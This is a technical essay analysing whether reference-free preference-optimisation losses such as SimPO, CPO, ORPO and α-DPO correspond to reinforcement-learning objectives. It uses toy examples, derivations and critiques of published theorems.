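The first step has a problem. If the ideal policy gives y_w a probability of 1, it must give y_l a probability of 0. Then log c is minus infinity and the DPO loss is plus infinity, so their sum is undefined.

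An easy repair is to let π_w give y_w some probability below 1. If d is π_w(y_w|x)^β, the second step now produces log[ (ac + bd)/a ], which is still at most log[ (a + b)/a ] because c and d are both at most 1. But this argument works for every reference policy that gives both responses some probability, including one that strongly favours bad answers, so it does not depend on the reference being ideal.

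So the bare likelihood loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on DPO's loss with any reference, and DPO's losses with different references have different minima. In the three-response example, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 2/7 with the original reference, 4/7 with the uniform reference, and about 91% with a reference of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The same loss bounds all three DPO losses from above, so the bound does not determine which of the three policies training will approach.

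For one pair, the gap equals minus the logarithm of a weighted average of c and d. The weight shifts from d to c as the policy comes to favour y_w, so the gap can change during training by as much as log(d/c), which is m, the reference's margin on that pair. The gap stays constant only if the reference gives both responses the same probability. The bound is least informative for an ideal reference, which puts far more probability on preferred responses.

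The ideal policy is also an odd choice of reference. Xu and colleagues describe π_w as the policy they hope to reach, not the one training starts from. DPO would reweight even an ideal reference by reward, and so overshoot it.

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, call the removal of the reference an "ad-hoc modification" that saves a second forward pass. They train translation models on pairs of a machine translation and its correction by a human editor, and they keep the reference terms. Since the reference never changes, they compute its log-likelihoods once, in advance, with a negligible effect on memory and speed. Efficiency is therefore not a reason to drop the reference when the dataset is fixed. They did not train a version without the reference for comparison, so their results do not show that dropping it does harm.

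The practical case for CPO comes from translation experiments. In Xu and colleagues' tests of a 13-billion-parameter model translating out of English, ordinary DPO slightly lowered the average score from one automatic judge, from 82.7 to 82.1, while CPO raised it to 85.7. The same judge's scores were also used to help pick the preferred translations, though this applied equally to DPO. CPO's full loss also trains the model to imitate preferred translations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a uniform reference.

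### Two meanings of "uniform"

In *α-DPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) go further than a bound and state, in Theorem 3.1, that SimPO is a special case of DPO with a uniform distribution U as the reference. They also plot the margin that DPO's usual reference produces during training and argue that it does not reliably separate preferred from rejected responses. If so, a constant margin would be no worse.

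The theorem's meaning depends on what U is uniform over. Suppose first that it gives each of N possible responses a probability of 1/N. The KL divergence of π from U is the average of log(N π(y|x)), or log N − H(π), so the RL objective becomes

E[ r(x,y) ] + β H(π) − β log N.

The last term is a constant, so this view is equivalent to the maximum-entropy RL view. In the three-response example, the optimum stays the same and its value falls from 1.946 to 0.847, a difference of ln 3. The arguments for the maximum-entropy account also apply here, as does the problem that nearly all strings are nonsense. The margin m is zero for every pair, so this U gives the bare likelihood loss and leaves γ unexplained.

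In their proof, Wu and colleagues use a different U. It picks each token at random from a vocabulary of V, which gives a response the probability V^(−|y|). Longer responses are then less likely, and the objective is

E[ r(x,y) ] + β H(π) − β ln V · E[ |y| ].

The extra term is a penalty of β ln V per token, or about 10.8β for a vocabulary of 50,000. It fixes one problem with the maximum-entropy objective, whose partition function is infinite unless something limits length. If one of the V tokens ends the response, V^(−|y|) is the probability of generating y by choosing each token uniformly at random, which produces responses of 50,000 tokens on average. These probabilities sum to one, so Z(x) is finite for any bounded reward.

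Nonsensical responses still dominate, however. Sensible and nonsensical responses of the same length receive the same penalty, so sensible ones need as large a reward advantage as before.

With this U, the margin in DPO's loss is

m = β ( |y_l| − |y_w| ) ln V.

The margin m depends on the lengths of the two responses. At β = 0.1, it is +10.8 when the preferred response is ten tokens shorter than the rejected one, and −10.8 when it is ten tokens longer. Wu and colleagues need m to be constant to equate it with γ. In their SimPO runs, they tried γ values between 0.3 and 1.6.

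The constant comes from an assumption in the proof that y_w and y_l come from "distinct subsets of the vocabulary" with fixed probabilities. Real responses don't fit this assumption, since preferred and rejected answers to a question about France will both contain "France" and "the". Even if preferred responses used only one set of 20,000 tokens and rejected responses another set of 30,000, each further token would still make a response less likely, so m would still vary with length.

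A constant margin would require a reference policy that assigns one probability to every preferred response and another to every rejected response. Such a policy is not uniform, and no one could specify it before seeing the labels. If a response beats one alternative and loses to another, no such policy exists, because that response would need both probabilities.

The step to length normalisation is also faulty, because Wu and colleagues divide the policy's log-likelihoods by length but not the reference's contribution, m. If they divided both, every response would have the same reference score, −ln V, and the margin would cancel. The theorem would then reduce to a smaller result, that SimPO with γ = 0 is a length-normalised version of DPO with a reference that picks tokens uniformly at random. This is correct, but the division by length does not come from DPO's derivation, so the result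 does not connect SimPO to the RL problem.

Wu and colleagues also suggest that tuning γ amounts to finding an "ideal" uniform reference. A given set of responses has only one uniform distribution, and its margin is zero, so there is nothing to tune. They concede that the uniform reference "somehow lacks a solid theoretical foundation", but they mean this as a criticism of SimPO, not of their own theorem.

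### References made from the policy

Their remedy is to let the reference follow the policy. In α-DPO it is proportional to

U(y|x) · ( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )^α,

where π_ref is the usual frozen model. At α = 0 this is the uniform reference. As α grows, the margin rises on pairs where the policy has already moved towards the preferred response, compared with π_ref. Wu and colleagues liken α = 1 to DPO, but at that value the policy cancels out of the basic loss altogether, and only π_ref and γ remain. In practice they keep α between 0.01 and 0.2, and they treat the reference as a constant when computing gradients.

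α-DPO scored higher than both DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with three families of models. This is evidence that an adjustable margin helps, and it would be equally good evidence if SimPO had no hidden reference. The theoretical guarantee is weaker. Wu and colleagues prove that, for small enough α, their loss is a lower bound, up to an error term, on SimPO's loss with responses sampled from a recent policy. But a lower bound on a loss can fall while the loss itself rises. Xu and colleagues at least had a bound in the useful direction.

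Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, offer a more general scheme. They begin with KL-regularised RL and replace the reference with a prior ζ(y), a single distribution over responses for all prompts. They then choose the prior that minimises the average KL penalty. This prior is the policy's output distribution averaged over prompts, and the remaining penalty is the mutual information between prompts and responses, which measures how much can be inferred about a prompt from its response. The resulting objective rewards good answers and penalises the policy for tailoring its answers to the prompt.

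This is a well-defined objective, even though its reference depends on the policy. It is not the one they connect with SimPO. To derive a loss, they stop optimising ζ and hold it fixed, which leads to DPO's loss with ζ in place of π_ref. They then recover existing methods by working out which ζ would reproduce each loss. For SimPO, in the notation used here, the answer is

ζ ∝ π(y|x)^(1 − 1/|y|) · e^(±γ/2β),

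with a plus sign for preferred responses and a minus sign for rejected ones. The algebra is right. Dividing π by this prior leaves π^(1/|y|), whose logarithm is the average log-likelihood per token, and the two half-margins add up to γ.

Tutunov and colleagues state that this requires assuming no response wins one comparison and loses another for the same prompt. They have in mind tasks such as mathematics, where an answer is either correct or incorrect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, though, any response sometimes wins and sometimes loses. The mutual-information argument also no longer applies to this prior, because it needs one prior for all prompts and this one varies with the prompt, as π does.

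The more serious problem is that the method works for any score s(x,y) that a logistic preference loss might compare. If ζ ∝ π e^(−s/β), then β log(π/ζ) equals s plus a constant, and the loss is "DPO with prior ζ". With β = 1 and ζ ∝ π², for instance, the score is −log π, and training makes preferred responses less likely than rejected ones. Because the correspondence covers even this loss, it doesn't establish anything particular to SimPO.

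Tutunov and colleagues say that, apart from one iterative method, the algorithms they recover typically use a fixed prior. But their own formula for SimPO contains π, the policy being trained. They also recommend optimising the prior alongside the policy, since this can only reduce the minimum loss. However, a prior that makes preferred responses improbable lowers the loss even if the policy doesn't change.

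In a third account, the unstated reference is the current policy itself. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, look for the reference that best balances closeness to the current policy π against closeness to the starting model π_0. The solution is proportional to π_0^(1−α) π^α. It equals π_0 at α = 0, which they label as DPO's frozen reference, and π at α = 1, which they label "self-referencing (SimPO-like)".

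The label is imprecise, because if the reference is the policy itself, every implicit reward is zero and DPO's loss is log 2 for all pairs and all policies. Treating the reference as a constant in the gradient gives a direction for training, but every pair then has the same weight, whereas SimPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already separates widely. The proof by Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane concerns the formula for the reference and does not derive SimPO's loss from it. Their table of methods lists SimPO's reference as "None", as does the table by Raheja and Pochhi.

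### Whether a moving anchor leaves an objective

An objective can be a well-defined function of the policy even if its reference depends on the policy, as in the mutual-information objective. But DPO's derivation of a loss from the objective then fails, because its formula for the optimal policy holds only if the reference is fixed while the policy varies.

To see the difference, suppose that each of the three responses is two tokens long, β is 1 and there is no target margin. Tutunov and colleagues' prior for SimPO is then proportional to the square root of π. SimPO's population minimiser has weights of 16, 4 and 1, so it gives A a probability of 76%. The corresponding prior has weights of 4, 2 and 1. Expected reward minus the KL divergence from that prior is 1.099.

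If a policy always answers A, its prior also puts all its probability on A, so the KL penalty is zero and the objective's value is 1.386. SimPO's minimiser does not maximise this objective. The policy that always gives the best response does, because its prior shifts to that response too, leaving no KL penalty. A KL penalty is supposed to prevent this kind of collapse.

A better reading treats the prior as a reference that changes between rounds. Each round holds the prior fixed, solves the KL-regularised problem and then rebuilds the prior from the new policy. If A and C start out equally likely, A becomes 4 times as likely as C after one round, 8 times after two and 11.3 times after three, and the ratio approaches 16. SimPO's minimiser is the policy that another round would leave unchanged. It is an equilibrium of a sequence of RL problems, each with its own fixed reference, rather than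 the solution to any single problem stated in advance.

This equilibrium exists only because the exponent 1 − 1/|y| is less than one. With the fully self-referencing policy, the exponent is one, and the ratio of A to C grows without limit, from 4 to 16 to 64 and so on. Repeated rounds then amount to maximising reward with no regulariser. For responses of 100 tokens, SimPO's exponent is 0.99, so each round closes only 1% of the remaining distance to the equilibrium, measured in log ratios.

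For responses of equal length n, the equilibrium reading is unnecessary, because a fixed uniform reference over the n-token responses gives the same policy in a single step. That policy is proportional to exp(n r/β), which is also the maximum-entropy optimum with β/n in place of β.

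## The view that no RL objective lies behind it

Meng and colleagues chose SimPO's score by considering how a model generates text after training, when no reference policy is used, rather than deriving the score from an objective. On the third view of reference-free losses, this explanation is complete, because the loss trains a classifier and need not correspond to any RL problem.

### A score chosen to match generation

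DPO training widens the gap in log(π/π_ref) between the preferred and rejected responses, but generation depends on π alone, so a pair can have the right order by implicit reward and the wrong order by likelihood. Meng and colleagues counted how often this happens in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with scored responses. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-likelihood in only about half of the training pairs. Even among pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, average log-likelihood ranked almost half the other way. SimPO's score is the average log-likelihood times β, so it always ranks responses in the same order as average log-likelihood.

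This mismatch occurs at DPO's optimum in the three-response example, where the worst answer, C, is the most probable because the reference policy favoured it. The decoding argument is therefore most persuasive when the reference policy is weak. In one such setting, with a model trained from Mistral-7B, a smaller β improved the AlpacaEval 2 score even though the model moved further from its starting point.

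The match with generation is looser than the argument implies. Beam search, which keeps several partial responses and finally picks the best, usually scores them by average log-likelihood. But Meng and colleagues evaluated their models with random sampling on AlpacaEval 2 and with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, on Arena-Hard. Plain sampling follows total likelihood, so in the earlier example of a 20-token and a 40-token response with equal averages, it produces the shorter one about a million times as often. The argument therefore supports training on the policy's likelihood better than it supports dividing that likelihood by length.

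### Losses that only rank

RRHF and SLiC-HF owe nothing to DPO's derivation. Their comparison terms are

RRHF: max( 0, (1/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − (1/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) )

SLiC-HF: max( 0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x) ),

where δ is a margin. Replace RRHF's hinge with a scaled logistic function, add a margin and remove the SFT term, and the result is SimPO. None of these steps involves RL, which is a good reason to doubt that SimPO needs an RL explanation.

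These two losses are also the clearest examples of preference losses without an RL optimum. Suppose most people, but not all, prefer A to B, so the pair appears in both orders. RRHF's comparison term then averages zero when A and B have equal scores and more than zero otherwise, so its minimum does not depend on which response people prefer. If A always won, every policy that scored A above B would have zero loss, however small the gap. SLiC-HF's term is lowest when the two log-likelihoods differ by exactly δ, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer A. The optimal policies in KL-regularised and maximum-entropy RL both depend on how much better one response is, but a hinge loss on a pair captures at most which one is better.

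A logistic loss does capture it, because the loss's minimum moves with the preference probability. The bare likelihood loss therefore has a maximum-entropy optimum, while SLiC-HF's comparison term does not, even though it is built from the same two log-likelihoods. Whether an RL objective fits a loss depends on the function that compares the scores, not on why the designers chose it.

Having such an objective has not visibly helped. CPO's comparison term is the bare likelihood loss, yet in the experiments of Meng and colleagues RRHF had a higher length-controlled win rate than CPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings (for example, 31.3% against 28.9% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct). The comparison is confounded because RRHF normalises by length and CPO does not. CPO also did better on Arena-Hard with both instruction-tuned models.

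### ORPO and the SFT term

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, started from a problem with imitation. They fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on only the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset, and the log-likelihoods of the rejected responses rose as well. Imitation teaches the model the general style of the data, which both responses share, and contains no penalty for the worse one. ORPO adds a mild penalty:

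−log p(y_w|x) − λ log σ( log[ p(y_w|x)/(1 − p(y_w|x)) ] − log[ p(y_l|x)/(1 − p(y_l|x)) ] ),

where p is the exponential of the average log-likelihood. In their main runs λ was between 0.1 and 0.25, so the first term, imitation, carries most of the weight.

If p is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.667, so their ratio is 1.5 and σ(log 1.5) is 0.6. The gradient of the comparison term raises log p(y_w|x) and lowers log p(y_l|x). Both changes are scaled by a common factor that shrinks as the odds ratio grows, and each has its own weight of 1/(1 − p). These weights increase with p, from 1.1 at p = 0.1 to 10 at p = 0.9, which contradicts Hong and colleagues' statement that they amplify the gradient when the likelihood is low.

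In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) show that when the two responses score about equally, ORPO's comparison term is close to SimPO's without the margin, with 1/(1 − p(y_l|x)) in place of β. This factor varies between pairs and during training, so it cannot be the fixed weight of a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) observe that nobody derived the odds score from an RL objective, the way Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO's score from one.

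That is true of the score's history, but an RL objective for the comparison term exists all the same. Take responses of one token, so that p equals π. At the population minimum, differences in log-odds equal differences in reward. The same policy maximises

E[ r(x,y) ] + Σ [ −π(y|x) log π(y|x) − (1 − π(y|x)) log(1 − π(y|x)) ],

where the sum runs over all responses and adds up the uncertainty about whether each one occurs. For the rewards in the running example, the optimum is 49% for A, 32% for B and 19% for C. It is an odd goal, and nobody has proposed it as one. But it meets the test of correspondence, which shows that a loss can have an RL objective that its designers never considered.

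The SFT term that ORPO shares with CPO averages over responses in the dataset, whereas an RL objective averages over responses that the policy generates. By itself, the SFT term reaches its minimum when the policy matches the distribution of preferred responses. The table gives the minima for CPO in the running example, with β = 1 and every pair compared equally often.

| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
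| Comparison term alone | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| SFT term alone | 49% | 33% | 18% |
| Both, equally weighted | 52% | 32% | 16% |

The SFT minimum depends on which pairs the annotators saw. If half of the comparisons were between B and C, and a quarter were between each of the other pairs, pure imitation would produce B 42% of the time and A 37%, because B would have more chances to win. The comparison term's minimum would not change. The sum of the two terms is best described as a compromise between modelling the winners in a dataset and ranking responses.

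The SFT term takes probability away from everything outside the dataset, which comparisons alone cannot do. Meng and colleagues suggest that this is why a Mistral-7B model largely kept its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after ORPO, scoring 42% compared with 22% after SimPO. An SFT term is not enough to preserve accuracy, though, since the model scored only 5% after RRHF, which also has one.

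Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that ORPO's SFT term was redundant because −log p(y_w|x) already appears in the expansion of the comparison term. But another part of the expansion cancels most of it. For example, halving the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.25, raises −log p(y_w|x) by 0.69 but the comparison term by only 0.06. Their experiments support the narrower claim that ORPO works better when SFT is a separate stage before preference training.

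Their main result is the best empirical support for doing without RL. When every method had the same two stages and was tuned, using DPO's ratio to a reference policy or ORPO's odds as the score made little difference. Whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered more. A pairwise loss depends on the gap between two responses, while a pointwise loss pushes one up and the other down independently. But no method clearly beat DPO, so deriving the score from RL did not hurt performance.

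### Marginal likelihood and perplexity

Some researchers have proposed other foundations for preference losses. Najafi and Fyshe (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, begin with KL-regularised RL, which they rewrite as the expected value of R = r + β log π_ref plus an entropy bonus. They drop the bonus and maximise

log Σ π(y|x) exp(R(x,y)).

This is a marginal likelihood. It treats the model's response as an unobserved draft that leads to the desired output with probability proportional to exp(R), and sums over all drafts.

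The estimate of the sum uses only the two responses in a preference pair, the preferred y_w and the rejected y_l. With s = log π + R, the estimate is log(e^(s_w) + e^(s_l)). Its gradient raises the log-likelihood of y_w with weight σ(s_w − s_l) and that of y_l with weight σ(s_l − s_w). Both weights are positive, so this term raises the log-likelihood of y_l too, and it gives y_w more weight only if s_w is already higher than s_l.

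The full method, MMPO, adds a second term modelled on DPO, log σ(s_w − s_l). This equals s_w − log(e^(s_w) + e^(s_l)), and the published code gives the two terms equal weight, so the logarithms cancel and only s_w remains. Since R does not depend on the policy being trained, the gradient is that of log π(y_w|x). MMPO is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and β, the reference policy and the rejected responses have no effect on it.

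The cancellation explains why Najafi and Fyshe found MMPO so stable when they varied β. MMPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's for models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, and lower for models with 360 million and 8 billion. These results are evidence about imitation, but provide little evidence about marginal likelihood as a foundation. Najafi and Fyshe also report that DPO always beat SimPO, but they ran SimPO with β no higher than 0.5, well below the published settings of 2.0 to 2.5.

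Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, remove the logistic function, β and the margin. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is 1/p in ORPO's notation. The SimPER loss is the inverse perplexity of the rejected response minus that of the preferred one:

−p(y_w|x) + p(y_l|x).

SimPER scored higher than SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 with all four models they tried, for example 48.5% to 44.7% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

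According to their theorem, minimising this loss approximately minimises the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the policy and the distribution of preferred responses. The proof leaves out length normalisation and shows only that the distance is at most 1 plus the loss. Different policies minimise the loss and the distance. In the running example, with one-token responses and every pair equally common, the distance is zero when the policy matches the distribution of preferred responses, at 49%, 33% and 18%. The loss is lowest when the policy always answers A, which gives a distance of 0.51.

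Averaged over the data, the loss for one-token responses is

−Σ π(y|x) [ w(y) − l(y) ],

where w(y) and l(y) are the shares of y among preferred and rejected responses. Apart from the minus sign, this is the policy's expected reward, if the reward for a response is w(y) − l(y). A, B and C have rewards of 0.31, 0 and −0.31. SimPER therefore does have an RL objective in this case, and a very simple one, with no penalty or bonus to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single answer.

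### Preferences as logical formulas

Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, set optimisation aside and translate losses into propositional logic. They write M(y) for the proposition that y is a valid response, and use the model's probability for y, with or without length normalisation, as the probability that M(y) is true. A loss is then minus the logarithm of the probability that some formula holds, given some condition. For ORPO's comparison term these are

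formula: M(y_l) → M(y_w)

condition: exactly one of M(y_w) and M(y_l) is true.

The formula means that if the rejected response is valid, the preferred one is too. Under the condition, either only y_w is valid, with probability p_w(1 − p_l), or only y_l is valid, with probability p_l(1 − p_w). The formula holds only in the first case. With the earlier values of 0.5 and 0.4, the cases have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, so the formula holds with a conditional probability of 0.6, the value that ORPO's odds ratio gave. CPO has the same formula with the weaker condition that at least one response is valid.

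For SimPO, the translation gives

formula: ( Ref(y_w) and M(y_l) ) → ( Ref(y_l) and M(y_w) )

condition: at least one side of the arrow is true.

This is DPO's formula, except that Ref describes a reference policy that Richardson and colleagues set by hand. They need this policy because their logic has symbols only for whether a model accepts a response, so they can express a constant such as γ only as a ratio of two probabilities. In the notation used here, the reference policy must make y_w more probable than y_l by a factor of exp(γ/β) after length normalisation, or about 2.2 at the Mistral-7B settings given earlier.

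They add that such a reference exists only if the data contain no cycles or transitive triples. If A beats B and B beats C, the reference must favour A over C by 2.2 × 2.2, or about 5 to 1, but if the data also include A beating C, that pair requires 2.2 to 1. The manual reference restates the margin and is not evidence that SimPO has a hidden reference policy.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues argue for the stronger reading, that the margin replaces the reference policy. When they added a margin to DPO, performance fell steadily as the margin grew, so the margin helps only when the reference is missing. This result fits their reading, but it would fit equally well if π_ref already supplied its own margins and adding another made the total too large.

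The logical account is most useful for finding new losses. Richardson and colleagues count up to 4.3 billion losses with the same ingredients as DPO's. In a small trial with a half-billion-parameter model, one new loss won 52% of comparisons against CPO, which is barely an improvement. The account does not fully explain what a loss optimises. CPO and SLiC-HF have the same formula and condition and differ only in the function applied to the result, but that function determines whether the minimum reflects the strength of people's preferences.

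### Responses that nobody compared

If SimPO only trains a classifier, success should mean ranking pairs correctly. Meng and colleagues found that raising γ kept improving accuracy on held-out pairs, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first rose and then fell. Ranking accuracy therefore cannot be the only measure of success, even for people who see the loss as a classification loss.

A further objection concerns responses outside the data, whose probabilities neither the bare likelihood loss nor DPO's determines. Suppose that the data compare only A with B. The reference policy in the running example gives A and B equal probability, so the two losses are the same function on these data. With β = 1, both are lowest whenever A is twice as likely as B. Two policies that meet this condition are:

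| Policy | A | B | C | KL-regularised objective | Maximum-entropy objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers C | 67% | 33% | 0% | −0.51 | 1.79 |
| Nearly always answers C | 2% | 1% | 97% | −0.10 | 0.19 |

A classification loss gives no reason to prefer either policy, although C is the worst response. Defenders of the classifier view can reply that DPO's loss doesn't separate the policies either. The table also supports their view, because the two RL objectives rank the policies in opposite orders, so training on the same loss cannot amount to pursuing both. CPO's full loss does separate the policies, because its SFT term favours the one that never answers C.

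An RL objective adds a standard for judging the whole policy, including the probabilities it gives to responses that nobody compared. That standard can be poor. KL-regularised RL gives a higher score to the policy that nearly always answers C, because the reference policy answered C 80% of the time. But the reply applies equally to DPO, which has an RL objective, so it cannot show that SimPO in particular lacks one.

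## Whether length normalisation and the margin break the correspondence

The proofs of correspondence so far cover the bare likelihood loss, which lacks SimPO's length normalisation and target margin. Much of SimPO's performance comes from those two additions. Meng and colleagues removed each in turn and measured the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. They tested a Mistral-7B model they had fine-tuned on public data (Mistral-Base) and the developer's own instruction-tuned version (Mistral-Instruct).

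| Training | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO in full | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| None (starting model) | 8.4 | 17.1 |

Without length normalisation, SimPO did worse than DPO, and on Mistral-Instruct it scored only two points above the starting model. The trained models produced long, repetitive text. The table has no row for the loss that the maximum-entropy derivation yields, which has neither addition, but the closest row is the weakest form of SimPO in both columns. If the additions break the correspondence, the derivation explains only a version of the loss that works badly, not the full SimPO loss.

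### The optimum with length normalisation

Set γ to zero and keep the division by length. With unlimited data, the difference between two responses' scores must equal the difference between their rewards, so each score equals the reward minus a constant c for the prompt:

(β/|y|) log π(y) = r(y) − c, or π(y) = exp( |y| (r(y) − c)/β ).

Raising c lowers every probability, so for a finite set of responses exactly one value of c makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy with that value of c is the population minimiser.

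Çağatan and Akgün describe length normalisation as "scaling the temperature with the response length", which means putting β/|y| in the place of β. Doing this in the formula for the maximum-entropy optimum gives a different policy, exp( |y| r(y)/β )/Z. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(y) = (β/|y|) log π(y) + (β/|y|) log Z.

The last term now depends on the length of the response, so it no longer cancels when we subtract one response's reward from the other's. The remainder is β log Z · ( 1/|y₁| − 1/|y₂| ), which is zero only if the responses are equally long or Z = 1.

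Scaling the temperature does not always minimise SimPO's loss. Suppose β is 1 and there are only two possible responses, one with one token and the other with two. Both have a reward of 0, so people are indifferent between them. Scaling the temperature gives each response a probability of 1/2, so their scores, which are their average log-likelihoods, are −0.693 and −0.347. But when people are indifferent, SimPO's loss is lowest if the scores are equal, which requires the short response to have some probability x and the long one x². Since x + x² = 1, the probabilities are 0.618 and 0.382.

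The normalising constant divides each response's weight once in the maximum-entropy formula but once per token in SimPO's, where it therefore reduces the weight of a long response more than that of a short one.

### Objectives that have this optimum

Length can enter an entropy-regularised objective in several ways. The table compares three, where n is the length of a response. The last two columns use the same two responses.

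| Objective | Formula | Optimal policy | One token | Two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-weighted reward | E[n·r] + βH | exp(n·r/β) / Z | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length-normalised entropy | E[r − (β/n) log π] | exp(n(r − k)/β − 1) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Reward per token | (E[n·r] + βH) / E[n] | exp(n(r − c)/β) | 0.618 | 0.382 |

The constant k, like c, makes the probabilities add up to one. Of these objectives, only reward per token has SimPO's optimum, and the proof is short. Call the best attainable value of that objective λ. Then for every policy,

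E[n·r] + βH − λE[n] ≤ 0,

with equality for the best policy. The left side is an ordinary maximum-entropy objective in which a response's reward is n(r − λ). Its maximum is β log Σ exp(n(r − λ)/β), and the policy that attains it is proportional to exp(n(r − λ)/β). Since the maximum is zero, those exponentials already add up to one. They are therefore SimPO's probabilities, with c = λ.

So c is the highest reward per token that any policy can earn, counting the entropy bonus. In the example, SimPO's optimum has an entropy of 0.665 and an average length of 1.382, so it earns 0.481 per token. An even split earns 0.462, and the optimum for length-normalised entropy earns 0.444.

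The policy can be seen as writing one response after another and receiving a reward of r(y) for each token of y. The objective is then its long-run average reward per token, including the entropy bonus. Average-reward problems like this are standard in RL.

The nearest published statement comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. They give every token in DPO's loss its own weight and derive the loss from an RL objective with a weighted KL penalty, although they describe the policy in the derivation as only "near-optimal". With length normalisation, they write, the loss maximises the average reward per token instead of the total reward. Their formula suggests that this means averaging each response's reward per token over responses, which leads to the length-normalised objective. But the phrase could also mean dividing total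 reward by total tokens, which leads to SimPO's optimum. Zhao and colleagues come close to the key step of the proof when they remark that maximising a reward divided by length is equivalent to maximising the reward minus a suitable length penalty.

Reward per token is a ratio, so it is not an RL objective in the strict sense defined at the start, which requires expected reward plus or minus a term that depends only on the policy. An objective of the strict form does exist, however. It is the length-normalised one with a bonus for brevity:

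E[ r − (β/n) log π ] + βE[1/n].

The derivative of this expression with respect to π(y) is r(y) − (β/n) log π(y). At the maximum, this derivative must be the same for every response, which is SimPO's condition. The expression is strictly concave, so the maximum is unique. SimPO without a margin therefore passes the test of correspondence for any finite set of responses, even though the maximum-entropy derivation does not apply to it.

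The strict objective and reward per token have the same optimum for every reward function, but they can rank other policies differently. In the example, a policy that gives the short response 73% of the time scores higher than an even split on the strict objective (1.271 against 1.270) but lower on reward per token (0.459 against 0.462). We can infer only the optimum from the loss, so we cannot tell from it which of the two objectives training optimises.

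### Where policy-gradient training settles

The brevity bonus looks contrived, but a common way of implementing an entropy bonus introduces it without anyone writing it down. In policy-gradient training, each update raises the probability of sampled responses that scored above average. Çağatan and Akgün use the score

r(y) − (β/|y|) log π(y),

and treat the second part as an ordinary reward, the way standard RLHF code treats the KL penalty. Such training can settle, with every response still possible, only when all responses have the same score. That again is SimPO's condition.

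The optimum for length-normalised entropy is different because the bonus depends on the policy. The full gradient therefore includes an extra term for the policy's effect on the bonus, equal to minus the gradient of βE[1/n]. Without length normalisation, the extra term is the gradient of a constant, which is zero, so ignoring it changes nothing. With length normalisation, the term isn't zero, and ignoring it is equivalent to adding βE[1/n] to the objective.

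In the example, under the 45–55 policy, the short response scores 0.80 and the long one 0.30. Policy-gradient training therefore shifts probability to the short response until both score 0.481, which happens when their probabilities are 0.618 and 0.382. With exact gradients and enough time, Çağatan and Akgün's online experiments would thus approach the optimum of SimPO without a margin for whatever reward they used. They are therefore a fairer test of SimPO's objective than the maximum-entropy derivation would suggest.

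### What the division by length changes

Length normalisation partly fixes a problem with the maximum-entropy objective, which has no optimum when rewards are bounded and response length is unlimited. SimPO's condition can still have a solution in that case. Suppose all responses have equal rewards and the vocabulary has V tokens, one of which ends the response. If the policy gives every token a probability of 1/V, all responses have the same average log-probability per token and their probabilities add up to one. This policy satisfies the condition, though it generates random text.

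The reward needed to keep nonsense rare also stops growing with length. In the earlier example with ten sensible tokens out of 50,000 at each position, good responses of 100 tokens needed a reward gap of about 852β to get half the probability at the maximum-entropy optimum. For responses of equal length, SimPO's optimum requires a gap of β ln 5,000, or about 8.5β, at any length. With β = 2, that gap means people choose the good response about 25 million times for every time they choose the nonsense. Those odds are high but not absurd for a sensible answer against random tokens. Preference data contain no such comparisons, though, so keeping nonsense out still depends mostly on the starting model.

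Reading r(y) as reward per token also assumes that people's preferences reveal a rate. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates two measures of length that derivations of this kind can confuse, the number of tokens and the number of units in which people give feedback. When people judge complete responses, the natural feedback length is one, however many tokens the response has. On that view, r(y) is the reward for the whole response, and nothing in how people gave feedback justifies multiplying it by |y|. This criticism does not apply to the strict objective with the brevity bonus, because that objective does not multiply the reward by length.

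The choice affects how much bad answers count against a policy. Suppose that half of a policy's answers are good, with a reward of 1 per token, and half are bad, with a reward of 0. If the good answers have 400 tokens and the bad ones 100, the average reward per token is 0.8 before any entropy bonus. If the lengths are swapped, it is 0.2. A policy can therefore improve on this objective by shortening its bad answers. At SimPO's optimum, too, length reduces the probability of a bad response much more than that of a good one, since the exponent is |y|(r(y) − c).

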